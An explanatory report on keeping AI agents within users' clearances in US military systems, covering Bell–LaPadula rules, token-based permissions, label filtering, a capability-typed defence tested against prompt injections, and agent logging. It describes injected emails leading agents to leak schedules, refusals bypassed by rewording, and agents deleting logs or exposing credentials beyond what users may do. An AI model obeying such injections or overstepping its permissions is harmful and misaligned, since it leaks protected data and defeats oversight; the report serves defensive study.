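Only one case in the table involved hostile input, and that case involved no known theft. Such attacks could be more common than this count suggests, because a successful prompt injection may go unnoticed if the attacker also makes the agent hide it, as participants in Gray Swan's competition usually had to. By contrast, the CISA uploads triggered alerts, and the visa applications arrived at a government office that could count them.

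## How can an agent be limited to what its user may see?

The US military faced an earlier version of the excess-permission problem when people with different clearances began to share one computer. In the 1970s, D. Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the research organisation MITRE developed mathematical rules, now known as the Bell–LaPadula model, for keeping such users within their clearances. The model helps explain why an AI agent that reads widely is hard to confine.

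### The Bell–LaPadula model

*Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) divides a computer into subjects and objects. A subject is a running program that acts for a user, and an object is something that holds information, such as a file or a message, so the captain's agent is a subject and her emails are objects.

Every subject and object has a label, made up of a classification level and a set of need-to-know categories, which work like today's compartments. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and its set includes all the other's categories:

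(L₁, C₁) dominates (L₂, C₂) if L₁ ≥ L₂ and C₁ ⊇ C₂

Here L is the level, C is the set of compartments, and ⊇ means "includes all of". For example, Secret with the RADAR compartment dominates Confidential with no compartments. Top Secret with no compartments does not dominate Secret with RADAR, despite its higher level, because it lacks that compartment.

A subject may read an object only if the subject's label dominates the object's. This rule stops a program with a Confidential label from opening a Secret file, but it doesn't stop a Secret program from copying that file into an unclassified one. Bell and LaPadula's second report added a rule about writing, which Bell (1974) refined in the third volume of *Secure Computer Systems*.

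In the refined version, each subject has a current label no higher than its clearance. The subject may read only objects whose labels its current label dominates, and may add text only to objects whose labels dominate its current label. It may both read and change an object only if its current label is the same as the object's. The usual short form of these rules is "no read up, no write down".

| Agent's current label | Read an unclassified email | Read a Secret email | Write an unclassified reply | Write a Secret summary |
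|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclassified | Yes | No | Yes | It may add text but not read the result |
| Secret | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Bell justified the writing rule by arguing that a program with a Secret file and an unclassified file open at the same time might copy Secret information into the unclassified file. That file's label would then be wrong, and the system could no longer control who saw the information. The rule therefore applies even if the program copies nothing.

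That strictness suits language models, because nobody can reliably trace which parts of a model's context influenced a particular sentence. Bell and LaPadula also ruled out answers that were only probably right, so a filter that catches 97% of hostile emails would not have met their standard.

### One Secret message among 200

Suppose the captain comes back from leave to 200 messages and asks her agent for a summary. One message is Secret and gives a new departure date for the squadron. The other 199 are unclassified. For simplicity, assume all 200 are on one system approved for Secret.

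The agent can start with an unclassified label and read 199 messages. It has to raise its current label to Secret to open the last one, and can then write only to objects labelled Secret or higher. The captain must therefore treat the summary as Secret, even if the Secret message contributed only one line or nothing to it.

In general, a summary gets the highest classification level of anything the agent read, plus all the compartments of those sources. If one message belonged to a compartment for a new bomber and another to a compartment for a spy satellite, only someone admitted to both could read the summary. Each additional source an agent reads can therefore reduce the number of people allowed to see what it writes.

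An agent that has read a Secret message can return to unclassified work only with an empty context and none of the notes it saved while working at Secret. Bell's rules let a subject lower its current label after a check on the objects it has open at that moment. Closing the message isn't enough, because its text stays in the agent's context, so the context itself has to count as an open Secret object.

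A human assistant could read all 200 messages and still write an unclassified summary by leaving out the new date. Bell exempted programs trusted to do the same from the writing rule, but only if someone has demonstrated that they will not mix information from different levels. Nobody can demonstrate that for a current language model, which draws on its whole context to produce each word. So a person has to check the summary before it moves to a lower level, and may miss a Secret fact that the model has reworded.

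### A separate agent for each level

An organisation can avoid most of this by running one agent per classification level, which the DoD's separate networks already encourage. One agent reads the 199 messages on NIPRNet and writes an unclassified summary. Another reads the Secret message on SIPRNet. It may also read copies of the other 199, since reading down is allowed, so it can give the captain a complete summary on the Secret network.

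Separating the agents causes problems when work crosses between levels. If a Secret message moves the departure from the ninth to the sixth, the unclassified agent cannot see the change and may confirm a delivery of spare parts for the eighth, two days after the squadron has gone. The Secret agent can spot the conflict but cannot email the supplier. The captain has to pass on the correction herself without revealing the new date, and even "please deliver by the fourth" hints at the change.

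Military staff have always had to do this, so the separate agents leave her no worse off. But they save her less time on tasks that involve both networks, which are probably the ones where she most needs help.

Separation by level also doesn't enforce need to know within a level. Edacheril Mathew, chief information officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said in August 2026 that roughly 600 organisations connect to JWICS. He argued that agencies putting AI on such networks need clear limits on what it may do, because one system's actions could otherwise affect every connected network, according to ExecutiveGov. A single Top Secret agent that could search all 600 organisations' files would have far more access than any of its users needs. Separation also doesn't stop an agent confined to unclassified files from combining them into something classified.

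### Whose permissions does the agent use?

The captain's agent could have its own account with broad permissions instead of using her credentials. But she could then ask it to do things she isn't allowed to do herself. Security engineers call an agent in this position a confused deputy.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand helped to write, gives the example of a company that lets an agent install security updates and, to make this easy, change almost any file. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, although the employee's would not. A military planner could similarly ask a headquarters agent to compare the readiness of every bomber squadron,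 including one whose aircraft belong to a special access programme he has never heard of.

The agencies also warn about systems that check permissions only once, when the agent starts. If an officer leaves a programme at noon, an agent that started at eight with her permissions could keep opening the programme's files all afternoon.

Their general advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to sensitive data. The US National Security Agency, part of the DoD, co-wrote this advice. Yet the DoD lets staff build agents on GenAI.mil and put CUI into the platform, and it is hard to see how CUI could count as non-sensitive. The advice is not binding, and the DoD may believe that its platform's controls reduce the risk enough.

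### An identity and a short-lived pass

For organisations that use agents anyway, the agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographically secured identity and short-lived credentials. They also want a person to approve high-impact actions, and say the system's designers, not the agent, should decide which actions those are, CyberScoop reported.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes how such a system could work. Its design is for agents that manage servers, but the part that handles identity would also suit an office agent. The design assumes that an attacker already controls every choice the agent makes.

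When the captain signs in, she receives a token, a digital pass that identifies her. Her agent has an identity of its own. Before the agent starts work, a gateway exchanges her token for a narrower one that names both her and the agent. The agent sends this with its request for the delivery schedule. The request goes through the gateway to a separate program, the tool server, which holds the real password to the file store. The tool server looks up what the captain may do and what the agent may do, and permits only what is on both lists:

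allowed actions = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions

The symbol ∩ means "what both have in common", so the agent can open only what both it and its user may read. If the captain may read personnel files but her supply agent may not, the agent cannot open them for her. If the agent may read every unit's schedules but she may see only her own squadron's, it can open only her squadron's. This prevents users from reaching data through an agent that has wider access than they do, which is known as the confused deputy problem. It also prevents an agent from automatically getting all of its user's access.

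The agent never sees the file store's password, so it could not paste it into a website. WIRED's sources allege that the contractor's coding agent did that with his credentials. The agent does hold the narrow token, but a thief could use it only for the same few actions and only until it expires.

In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) go further. They would prefer an agent to receive permissions when a task begins and lose them when it ends, so that it has none between tasks. They also point out that a series of steps, each authorised, can add up to something nobody approved. Standards for this are still being developed. A centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began a project on the identity and authorisation of AI agents only in 2026.

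It is not clear how well such designs work in practice. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements and proposes tests for others to run. Someone also has to decide what each task requires. "Find the supplier's question" needs very little access, but "prepare the squadron's move" could justify access to many of the base's files. If the model chooses its own permissions, misleading input can lead it to request too many.

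A token also controls only which individual actions the agent may take. If the captain and her agent may both read a Secret schedule and send email, the agent can read the schedule and then email it out, because each step is permitted.

### Filtering documents before the model reads them

When an agent searches shared files, it is safest to check the user's clearance before any text reaches the model. Each passage in the search index needs to carry the security label of the document it came from. The search software takes the user's clearance and compartments from the organisation's own directory, not from anything the user or the model has written. It then searches only the passages whose labels fall within the user's clearance and compartments, and adds the best matches to the model's context.

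Searching everything and then telling the model to withhold what the user may not see is much weaker. The forbidden passages are already in the model's input, so its answer may reflect them even if it never quotes them. For example, an officer without access to the squadron's departure date might ask whether to book its gym for the tenth. An agent that has been given the date and instructed to keep it secret might still answer that there is no need, which would suggest that the squadron will be gone by then.

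Each passage must keep its label when it is indexed. Software usually builds the index with an administrator's access, so a passage that loses its label becomes available to everyone. The index must also reflect changes to a document's label or a person's access. Bell noted in 1974 that a file's name can itself be Secret, in which case an unclassified directory that lists the name reveals the secret. A search tool that reports "three results hidden" has the same weakness, since it confirms that something exists.

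Limiting an agent is harder when a group shares it. If five officers use an agent in the same chat, it can safely retrieve only what all five may read, because all five will see the answer. If a sixth officer with a lower clearance joins, the agent's access should narrow immediately, and it should not continue with material it retrieved for the first five still in its context.

This scheme works well for compartments because an organisation keeps lists of who is in them. It works less well for ordinary need to know, which depends on a person's current assignment. A directory may not record that assignment, and in most offices nobody has written down which of 10,000 Secret documents a given analyst needs this month.

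### The Army's prototype network

The US Army ran into this problem with Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a system meant to give soldiers and commanders a shared, live picture of the battlefield. The defence company Anduril won a $100 million contract for a prototype, with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms as partners. Eight weeks later, Anduril had a version working in a field test.

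In a memo dated 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology chief responsible for authorising the prototype of Anduril and Palantir's battlefield communication system, said it should be treated as "very high risk". Chiulli wrote, "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing". Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or operational need, and no log recorded what they did. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025) adds that the platform ran other companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had over 200 flaws that still needed to be assessed.

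In passages Pomerleau quotes in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Chiulli listed spillage among the dangers and blamed an apparent "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

The companies and the Army did not dispute that the memo was genuine. Anduril called it an outdated snapshot and said normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. That is a narrower claim, because a system can include a secure component and still let every user see all the data. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process for ranking and mitigating weaknesses. Executive Gov reported that the risks were resolved, but "mitigated" can mean only that they were reduced.

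By August 2026 the platform combined more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers, and the Army had asked for $4 billion to keep testing and building it. In *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (Axios, 2026), officials said that every application goes through code scans and a risk assessment before it joins the platform. In a recent test, monitoring tools detected odd behavior in one application and automatically cut it off while investigators examined it. The officials also said that security had shaped the platform from the beginning, which is hard to reconcile with Chiulli's memo.

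Scans and quarantines address Chiulli's complaint about unverified software, but they do not show that a soldier can now open only what he is cleared for and needs. Excess access matters more as AI spreads through the platform, because an agent can search all the files it has access to in answer to one question, while a lieutenant with the same access has to open them one at a time.

Soldiers using an early version had to type long passwords repeatedly while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles, so commanders made the suppliers redesign it to need a single login, with further checks in the background. The redesign was sensible, but any limit on what a soldier sees now has to work without further input from him.

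### Checking the agent's program before it runs

Tokens don't stop an agent from reading a secret in one permitted step and sending it out in another. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from EPFL, a Swiss university, presents a method for this case. The agent writes a short program instead of calling tools directly. A compiler, the software that prepares a program to run, first checks where protected information could go.

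The check uses types, which identify what kind of thing a value is, such as a number or text, for the compiler. The researchers added a type called "Classified", a sealed container for any protected data, including passwords. They also represented each permission, such as the right to write to a particular file, as a program value called a capability. The compiler tracks which code can use each capability.

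Suppose the captain asks what has changed between two versions of a protected delivery schedule. The work would go as follows:

1. A cloud model, which the system does not trust, writes a program in the language Scala. It has not seen either schedule.
2. The compiler checks the program and refuses to run it if any part could move protected data to a forbidden place.
3. The program fetches both schedules, which arrive in sealed containers.
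4. The program compares them inside the containers, and the list of differences comes out sealed as well.
5. A second model, which runs locally and has no tools, turns the list into a summary. This too stays sealed.
6. The captain reads the summary on her own screen. The cloud model receives only the word "Classified" and a row of asterisks.

Steps 4 and 5 depend on a restriction. Code may work on the contents of a container only through a pure function, which computes a result from its input and does nothing else. It can't write to a file, contact a website or print to the screen. If T is the type of the contents and U the type of the result, the rule is:

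Classified[T] and a pure function T → U give Classified[U]

A function that emails the schedule to someone is not pure, because it uses the capability to send email. This capability appears in the function's type, so the compiler rejects the program before anything runs. It does so whether the cloud model wrote the function by mistake, because of a prompt injection or because its supplier is hostile.

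A sandbox would not catch the same leak. The agent is allowed to read the file and to contact the cloud model, so it can send information from the file to the model without leaving the sandbox.

To test the method, Odersky and colleagues gave an agent a software project with a folder of secrets, including access keys and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections and added 11 requests in which the user openly tried to get the secrets or posed as someone entitled to them. They ran the resulting 131 trials on each model, with and without the sealed containers.

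| Model | Trials without a leak, containers on | Trials without a leak, containers off | Tasks completed, on | Tasks completed, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 131 of 131 | 129 of 131 | 99.2% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 131 of 131 | 120 of 131 | 90.0% | 88.3% |

Without the containers, MiniMax M2.5 disclosed secrets in 8 of the 11 openly malicious requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted all 120 injections, but two of the impersonations worked on it. It also completed fewer tasks, partly because it often ran out of time, so the large gain in its completion rate may not carry over to other work. The researchers also adapted a standard set of prompt-injection tests to their system, which blocked every attack but one.

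Writing programs in an unfamiliar style did little harm to the models' performance. On simulated customer service, three models did 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points better than with ordinary tool calls. On repairing real software, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% of problems instead of 43.3%.

Seeing no leaks does not rule out a low leak rate. If the true rate were 2%, there would still be a 7% chance of seeing none in 131 independent trials (0.98^131 ≈ 0.07). The compiler's logic is a better reason for confidence because it also covers programs that nobody has tested. Computer-checked proofs exist for the core of that logic, but Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that there is not yet a proof for the restricted version of Scala their agents use.

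The guarantee has other gaps. A program could leak a single bit through timing, for instance by running longer if the schedule contains the word "Guam". The compiler cannot check outside commands that the program starts. The local model has to be trustworthy, although a hostile document could at worst make it write a misleading summary, because the model cannot send anything. The tests also only separated secret files from other files, while a military system would need several levels and many compartments.

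Applied to the captain's 200 messages, the method would let a cloud model organise the work without raising its own label to Secret. The model would see 199 messages in plain text and the Secret one as a sealed container. It could file the Secret message and have it summarised for her, but it could not react to contents it had not read, so it would still confirm the delivery for the eighth.

### When the labels are wrong

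Every method so far relies on correct labels. If someone marks a Secret message as unclassified, the Bell–LaPadula rules let any program read it, the search filter passes it to any user, and the compiler does not seal it.

Labeling a message too high is less dangerous than labeling it too low, but the mistake spreads quickly once agents write summaries. Suppose each of 200 unclassified messages has an independent 0.5% chance of being labeled Secret by mistake. The chance that at least one is mislabeled is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%, so an agent that read all 200 would usually produce a summary that readers had to treat as Secret needlessly.

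In October 2026, Deputy Secretary Feinberg ordered a trial of AI tools meant to improve the labels. It is due to start on a small scale within six months, using the Air Force's Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME). *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that if the trial succeeds, ACME will become the DoD's single authoritative reference for original classification decisions. The department also has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. It did not immediately answer questions about which AI models it would use.

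A single reference could settle many inconsistencies, such as two offices that grade the same radar differently. But a wrong entry would have wider effects than a single mislabelled memo, because it would mislead every person and program that relied on the reference.

Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, expected automation to help with both over- and under-classification. He thought most information is not sensitive enough for a wrong label to matter much. But he warned that AI could misclassify material faster than people do, and that quicker release to allies could expose it through their weaker security. Faster declassification could also give an adversary more harmless-looking information to piece together.

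Designated officials must still make the original decisions, so ACME will presumably propose labels for them to approve. This will give less protection if each official has many proposals to review, because someone who approves 500 a day is unlikely to read the documents behind them.

In a cautious trial, experienced officials would label a sample of documents without seeing ACME's answers, and the testers would count the two kinds of error separately. An overall accuracy of 99% would not be very reassuring if most of the errors were Secret documents marked as unclassified.

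### Training a model on classified data

A label on a document does not help once a model has learned from the document. In March 2026 a US defence official described plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, large language models on classified networks could read such data but not learn from it. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, relaying reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives surveillance reports and battlefield assessments as examples of what the models might learn from.

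Engineers would train a copy of a company's model on the classified data in accredited data centres. The DoD would keep ownership of the data, and the company's staff would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance. These precautions restrict access during training but don't control who can query the finished model.

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Each document slightly changes many weights, which also reflect many other documents. No separate set of weights holds the report on one informant, so an access check can't block that report alone. Everyone who uses the model uses the same weights. Engineers can train it to refuse certain questions, but refusal depends on the model's own judgement, and a user may get round it by rewording the question.

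Under the Bell–LaPadula rules, a trained model takes the highest level in its training collection and all the collection's compartments, because the training program reads every document before writing the weights. Only people admitted to every compartment could use the model. Strictly applied, the rules would also give its answers the same label, even answers about routine matters such as canteen opening hours.

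Leaving compartmented material out of the training data would help enforce classification levels. A model trained only on Secret documents could serve people with Secret clearances. But it might tell any of them about any of the documents, which the need-to-know rule is meant to prevent.

The DoD could train a separate model for each compartment, or a small add-on that loads only for people admitted to that compartment. Each would learn from less data, and none could find connections between programmes, which may be a large part of the appeal of training on secrets. Alternatively, the DoD could keep the secrets in documents, where a filter can withhold them, and use training only to teach general skills such as reading radar images or following the format of an intelligence report.

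A model does not retain everything it trains on, and a fact that appears once in a large collection may not be recoverable. The official said the DoD would first try the approach on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images, to see how well the models perform. That trial would not show whether someone could extract secrets from a model. To test that, engineers could plant invented facts in the training data and have testers try to extract them. Any success would show that the model leaks, but even if the testers failed, someone with a better question might succeed later.

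## What should be logged, and when do the logs become a risk?

Limits on agents can fail, and people sometimes bypass them, so an organisation also needs a record of what its staff and software did. Security staff can search the record for signs of misuse, such as an account that opens 500 files at three in the morning. After a leak, investigators can use it to work out what got out and how. US law also requires officials to preserve records of government business, so that Congress, the courts and historians can see how they reached a decision.

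These purposes require different records. Raising an alarm requires only a few facts about who did what, but they must be available within seconds. A historian wants the actual wording of the messages, perhaps 30 years later.

### Messages that delete themselves

The Signal chat of March 2025 served none of these purposes well. No DoD system had a copy that could be checked for outsiders, and the inspector general's investigators had to rely partly on a magazine's transcript. The missing records also led to a lawsuit.

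On 25 March the nonprofit American Oversight sued Hegseth and four other agency heads under the Federal Records Act. The Act requires an agency head to tell the Archivist of the United States about any actual or threatened unlawful deletion of records. If the agency head does nothing, or took part in the deletion, the Archivist must ask the attorney general to act. The acting Archivist at the time was Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who had been in the chat.

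Two days later the two sides agreed in court that the agencies would try to preserve the chat's messages from 11 to 15 March. The Treasury could save only those from 15 March. The CIA saved none, according to American Oversight's *Who Deleted CIA Director Ratcliffe’s Signal Messages?* (2025). When CIA staff looked on 31 March, they found the chat's name and two notices about changed settings.

Signal's disappearing-message timer may explain the Treasury's gap. Democracy Forward, which brought a separate lawsuit, cites reports that officials had set messages to disappear after as little as one week. The CIA's result is harder to explain this way, because Waltz had reportedly set the timer to four weeks on 15 March, so that day's messages should have lasted until 12 April. American Oversight concluded that someone had deleted them, possibly after the court's order. The government denied that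 CIA Director John Ratcliffe had failed to comply.

On 20 June 2025, Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *American Oversight v. Hegseth* that the five agencies' written policies were adequate. All five require staff who use an outside app for official business to copy the messages into an official system, generally within 20 days. But if the app deletes messages after one week, they will be gone before someone who waits until the second week can copy them.

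Courts cannot review an individual employee's breach of such a policy. American Oversight therefore had to show that whole agencies tolerated the deletions, but its evidence covered only the people in charge. Boasberg also held that he could do nothing about messages that had already disappeared, because American Oversight had itself argued, to show that the case was urgent, that nobody could recover deleted Signal messages. He ordered only that the agency heads report chats whose records were still at risk and that Rubio ask the attorney general to protect those records.

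The parties began settlement talks that September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Oversight v. Hegseth*. The agencies filed new declarations on 30 April 2026, and the court dismissed the case the next day at both sides' request (Bloomberg Law's *Trump Cabinet, Nonprofit End Suit Aiming to Recover Signal Chat* (2026)). The dismissal was "with prejudice", so American Oversight cannot bring the same claims again. Boasberg's preliminary ruling is therefore the last substantive one in the case, and no court has finally decided whether the deletions were illegal.

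A different law, the Presidential Records Act, covers the president's senior advisers, so it probably covered Waltz's messages. In April 2026 the Justice Department declared the act unconstitutional, and the White House counsel replaced it with guidance that appeared to omit disappearing messages. Polantz and Sneed (2026), in *Judge halts White House’s rollback of presidential records-retention policies*, report that another federal judge, John Bates, put the change on hold on 20 May. His order did not directly restrict the president or vice president.

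According to the American Historical Association (2026), one of the plaintiffs, Bates's order bars disappearing messages for presidential records unless the sender copies an official account. This rule does not apply to the DoD, but it is better than a 20-day deadline because the official copy exists before the message can disappear.

### TeleMessage

An app can also make the official copies automatically. A Reuters photographer photographed Waltz using one at a cabinet meeting on 30 April 2025. It was a modified version of Signal from TeleMessage, an Israeli company owned by the American firm Smarsh. TeleMessage also sold archiving versions of WhatsApp, Telegram and WeChat, and its customers included banks and government agencies. The US government had used its products since at least February 2023, according to a description quoted in *DDoSecrets publishes 410 GB of heap dumps, hacked from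 TeleMessage's archive server* (Lee, 2025).

End-to-end encryption stops anyone from copying readable messages in transit, so TeleMessage copied them on the phone. The journalist Micah Lee worked out the process from the source code of the Android version (Lee (2025), in *Despite misleading marketing, Israeli company TeleMessage, used by Trump officials, can access*):

1. The phone receives a message and decrypts it, as it would with ordinary Signal.
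2. The app puts a copy in a queue on the phone.
3. At intervals, the app sends the queued copies to TeleMessage's archive server, which ran on Amazon's public cloud in Virginia.
4. The server passes them to the customer's own archive, such as an email server.

Customers who used Microsoft 365 as their archive collected messages once a day, so a message could wait on TeleMessage's server for up to 24 hours. People who wrote to a TeleMessage user from the ordinary Signal app could not tell that their messages were being held there.

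TeleMessage's server held readable copies of messages, according to the US government's vulnerability database (NIST's *CVE-2025-47729 Detail* (2025)), although the company had advertised end-to-end encryption "from the mobile phone through to the corporate archive". A Smarsh executive insisted, "We do not de-encrypt", according to CJR, a journalism magazine. That could be true if it means only that the phone had already decrypted the messages, but they still weren't end-to-end encrypted as advertised.

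TeleMessage could have had the phone encrypt each copy with a public key whose private key was held only by the customer's archive. The server in the middle would then have relayed copies it could not decrypt.

In early May a hacker broke into the server in about 20 minutes. Anyone on the internet could open a particular page on it and download a snapshot of the server's memory, a type of file engineers use for debugging. The snapshots contained readable messages, and usernames and passwords that let the hacker log in to TeleMessage's control panel.

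One screen of the control panel listed names, phone numbers and email addresses for what may have been 747 customs officials. Lee and Cox (2025), in *The Signal Clone the Trump Admin Uses Was Hacked*, confirmed parts of the data by phoning some of those numbers. The hacker did not obtain messages from Waltz or cabinet members. A second hacker broke in soon afterwards and downloaded a large cache of files.

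Reuters' *Hacker who breached communications app used by Trump aide stole data* (2025) later identified more than 60 government users in the leaked material, including disaster responders, diplomatic staff, Secret Service members and at least one White House staffer. It did not name the DoD among the agencies affected. The messages covered about one day, and many were fragments. Reporters found nothing clearly sensitive, although some messages concerned senior officials' travel. Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker, told Reuters that a list of who wrote to whom, and when, was "top-tier intelligence access" even without the text of the messages.

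TeleMessage suspended the service on 5 May. The customs agency disabled the app, and the Secret Service said a small group of its employees had used it. FEMA, the disaster agency, said it had no evidence that its information was compromised, but it did not respond when Reuters sent it copies of internal FEMA messages.

CISA advised users to stop using the product unless Smarsh told them how to make it safe. On 12 May it added the flaw to its list of flaws known to have been exploited by hackers, which gave federal agencies until 2 June to deal with it. SecurityWeek pointed out that the fault was on TeleMessage's server, so agencies could do little except stop using the app. CISA added another TeleMessage flaw, an insecure default setting, to the list on 1 July (NIST's *CVE-2025-48927* (2025)). Senator Ron Wyden asked the Justice Department to investigate the company.

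It is not known whether Waltz was already using TeleMessage in March. If he was, the company's server would have received the strike plans, and an archive might still hold messages that had disappeared from other members' phones.

### What belongs in an agent's log

A message archive shows what people wrote to each other. An agent's log has to cover much more, because an agent also opens files, contacts websites and changes things.

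Podala Narasimha lists untraceable actions among ten main threats from agents. An organisation may be unable to connect an action to the person who requested it, the prompt, or the approval. The proposed remedy is a single trace linking all of these to every use of the model and every tool call. The gateway and the servers should write the log, because an agent under an attacker's control could omit or invent entries.

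Here is an invented log for the captain's reply to the spare-parts supplier. Each line would also include a shared request number, the captain's staff number, the agent's identity and the exact model version.

| Time | Action | Item or destination | Label | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Captain asks for a draft reply | Supply agent | Unclassified | Login valid |
| 09:14:05 | Agent reads three emails | Messages 8812, 8840 and 8851 | Unclassified | Allowed |
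| 09:14:08 | Agent tries to open a web page | Address outside the approved list | None | Blocked |
| 09:14:11 | Agent reads one passage | Delivery schedule, version 6 | CUI | Allowed |
| 09:14:16 | Agent saves a draft | Drafts folder, fingerprint 7c1e | CUI | Allowed |
| 09:21:40 | Captain approves the reply | Edited text, fingerprint a90b | CUI | Approved by captain |
| 09:21:41 | Mail server sends the reply | Supplier's registered address | CUI | Sent |

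A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from a text. Changing even one character almost always produces a different code, so the two different fingerprints show that the captain edited the draft before she approved it. Approval after seven minutes, rather than two seconds, suggests that she read it.

The blocked request is probably the most useful line in the log. The captain's task did not require a web page, so one of the three emails may contain a planted instruction. An investigator would need the raw emails, because the instruction may not be visible on the screen.

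The log should list everything the agent read, since any of it may have influenced the reply. It should also record the model version, because the supplier may change the model soon afterwards. Even the same version may respond differently the second time, so investigators cannot count on rerunning the task to find out what happened.

### Whose name is in the log?

Now suppose the agent uses the captain's own login and can send mail without her approval. At 3:12 a.m. it reads a hostile email and sends the delivery schedule to a stranger. The mail server's log lists the captain as the sender. She was asleep but has little evidence to prove it, and investigators may spend their first days on the wrong suspect. Because the log would look the same either way, a dishonest officer could also send the schedule deliberately and blame the agent.

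A shared login also weakens detection. Many alarms are triggered by departures from a person's usual behaviour. Once an agent opens hundreds of files a day in the captain's name, a thief who has her password can do the same without looking unusual.

If WIRED's sources are right about the Accenture contractor, DoD investigators could face this problem on a large scale, because ordinary login records would probably show two months of the agent's actions as the contractor's. Investigators could only infer which actions were the agent's, perhaps from typing speed or working hours.

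Even when an agent has its own account, the log should name both the agent and the person who made the request. If five officers share a planning agent, the entry "planning agent opened the file" does not identify the officer who asked. Podala Narasimha's design records both identities in the log.

### When the log is as secret as the messages

The specimen log contains no message text, so an investigator could not tell from it whether the agent's reply disclosed a Secret date in different words. An organisation may therefore want to save every prompt and output in full, but the log would then contain everything the agent was supposed to protect.

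The copies also add up quickly. A simple logger saves the early material again each time the software resends the context. If each of n steps adds k words, the logger stores

k + 2k + … + nk = k × n(n + 1)/2 words

A task with 20 steps of 1,000 words each produces 20,000 words of material. If each step's log entry also repeats everything from the earlier steps, the log grows to 210,000 words. Saving only the new material at each step avoids this.

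Under the Bell–LaPadula rules, a full log has the highest classification level of anything in it, along with all the compartments of its contents. An agent working on unclassified mail could still add entries to a Secret log, but an attacker who hijacked the agent could not use it to read other people's entries.

| Method | What it protects | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Passwords and other secrets with a recognisable form | Misses most operational facts and may remove evidence |
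| Separate storage at the highest label | Full text, from most staff and from intruders on ordinary systems | Few people can search it, and one break-in exposes everything |
| Retention limit | Older material | Evidence may be gone before anyone discovers a leak |

Redacting passwords costs little, since an investigator needs to know that the agent sent one but rarely needs the password itself.

Storing the index and the full text separately gives more protection. The organisation can keep an index like the specimen where security staff can search it, and put the full text in a locked store that two officials must agree to open. The index still needs protection, as Williams's remark about the TeleMessage data suggests. A line showing that a squadron's supply officer wrote to a fuel depot on a particular Pacific island reveals a good deal. A fingerprint can also expose the text it replaces.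 If that text is only a date, a thief can compute the fingerprint of every day in the year and find the match, unless the software mixes a secret key into the calculation.

Keeping messages longer helps investigators but exposes more if the archive leaks. The TeleMessage data that Reuters examined covered only about a day, and a comparable leak from a five-year archive could have been far worse. But if the text is deleted after 30 days, investigators who discover a two-month incident on its last day will have no text from the first half. A reasonable compromise is to delete the full text after some months and keep the smaller index for years. Someone must also be able to stop the deletion immediately when a leak or lawsuit is discovered.

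### Prompts as official records

Security staff cannot choose these periods alone, because some prompts and outputs may be federal records. The Federal Records Act applies regardless of the software used. It requires agencies to document their decisions and essential transactions, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted that it also aims to prevent "the creation of unnecessary records".

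On that reading, an office probably does not need to keep a request to shorten a slide. A general's exchange with an agent about two possible strike plans is different, because it may be the only evidence of why he chose one. The final order would not mention the rejected plan or a mistake in the agent's comparison. The office could copy exchanges like this into its records system and let the rest of the log expire.

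The DoD's 20-day rule applies to messages in a "non-official electronic messaging account". It is unclear whether this includes a personal chatbot account, but the risk is similar because the government may have no copy of its own, and the user or the company can delete theirs.

Approved tools also leave copies of data with suppliers. OpenAI's promise not to train its public or commercial models on GenAI.mil data does not by itself limit how long anyone keeps that data. A contract would need to set separate retention periods for saved conversations, text flagged by safety classifiers, debugging files and backups. Even if TeleMessage's customers had a careful policy for their own archives, the company's debugging files could still have exposed their messages.

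## What has to happen after sensitive information enters an AI tool?

The US government's procedure for classified information that ends up on the wrong computer predates AI chatbots. CNSS, the committee that sets security rules for the government's most sensitive systems, issued the *National Instruction on Classified Information Spillage* (2008). The instruction covers spills onto government, commercial and private computers, so it applies to AI tools. A DoD security checklist on STIG Viewer's *Security Incident/Spillage* (2025) still cites it.

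The DoD's own information security manual, in an edition from the Department of the Air Force (2022), goes into more detail. A shorter list appears as control IR-9 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the federal catalogue of security measures. Taken together, they require staff to:

1. Report the spill immediately to the information's owner, the local security manager and the incident response centre.
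2. Isolate the affected accounts, computers and backups, and preserve the evidence.
3. Identify what spilled and trace every copy.
4. Clean whatever holds a copy, and check that the cleaning worked.
5. Assess the damage and correct the cause.

Staff treat the spill as a possible compromise until an inquiry establishes whether anyone unauthorised got the information.

### A Secret paragraph on an unclassified network

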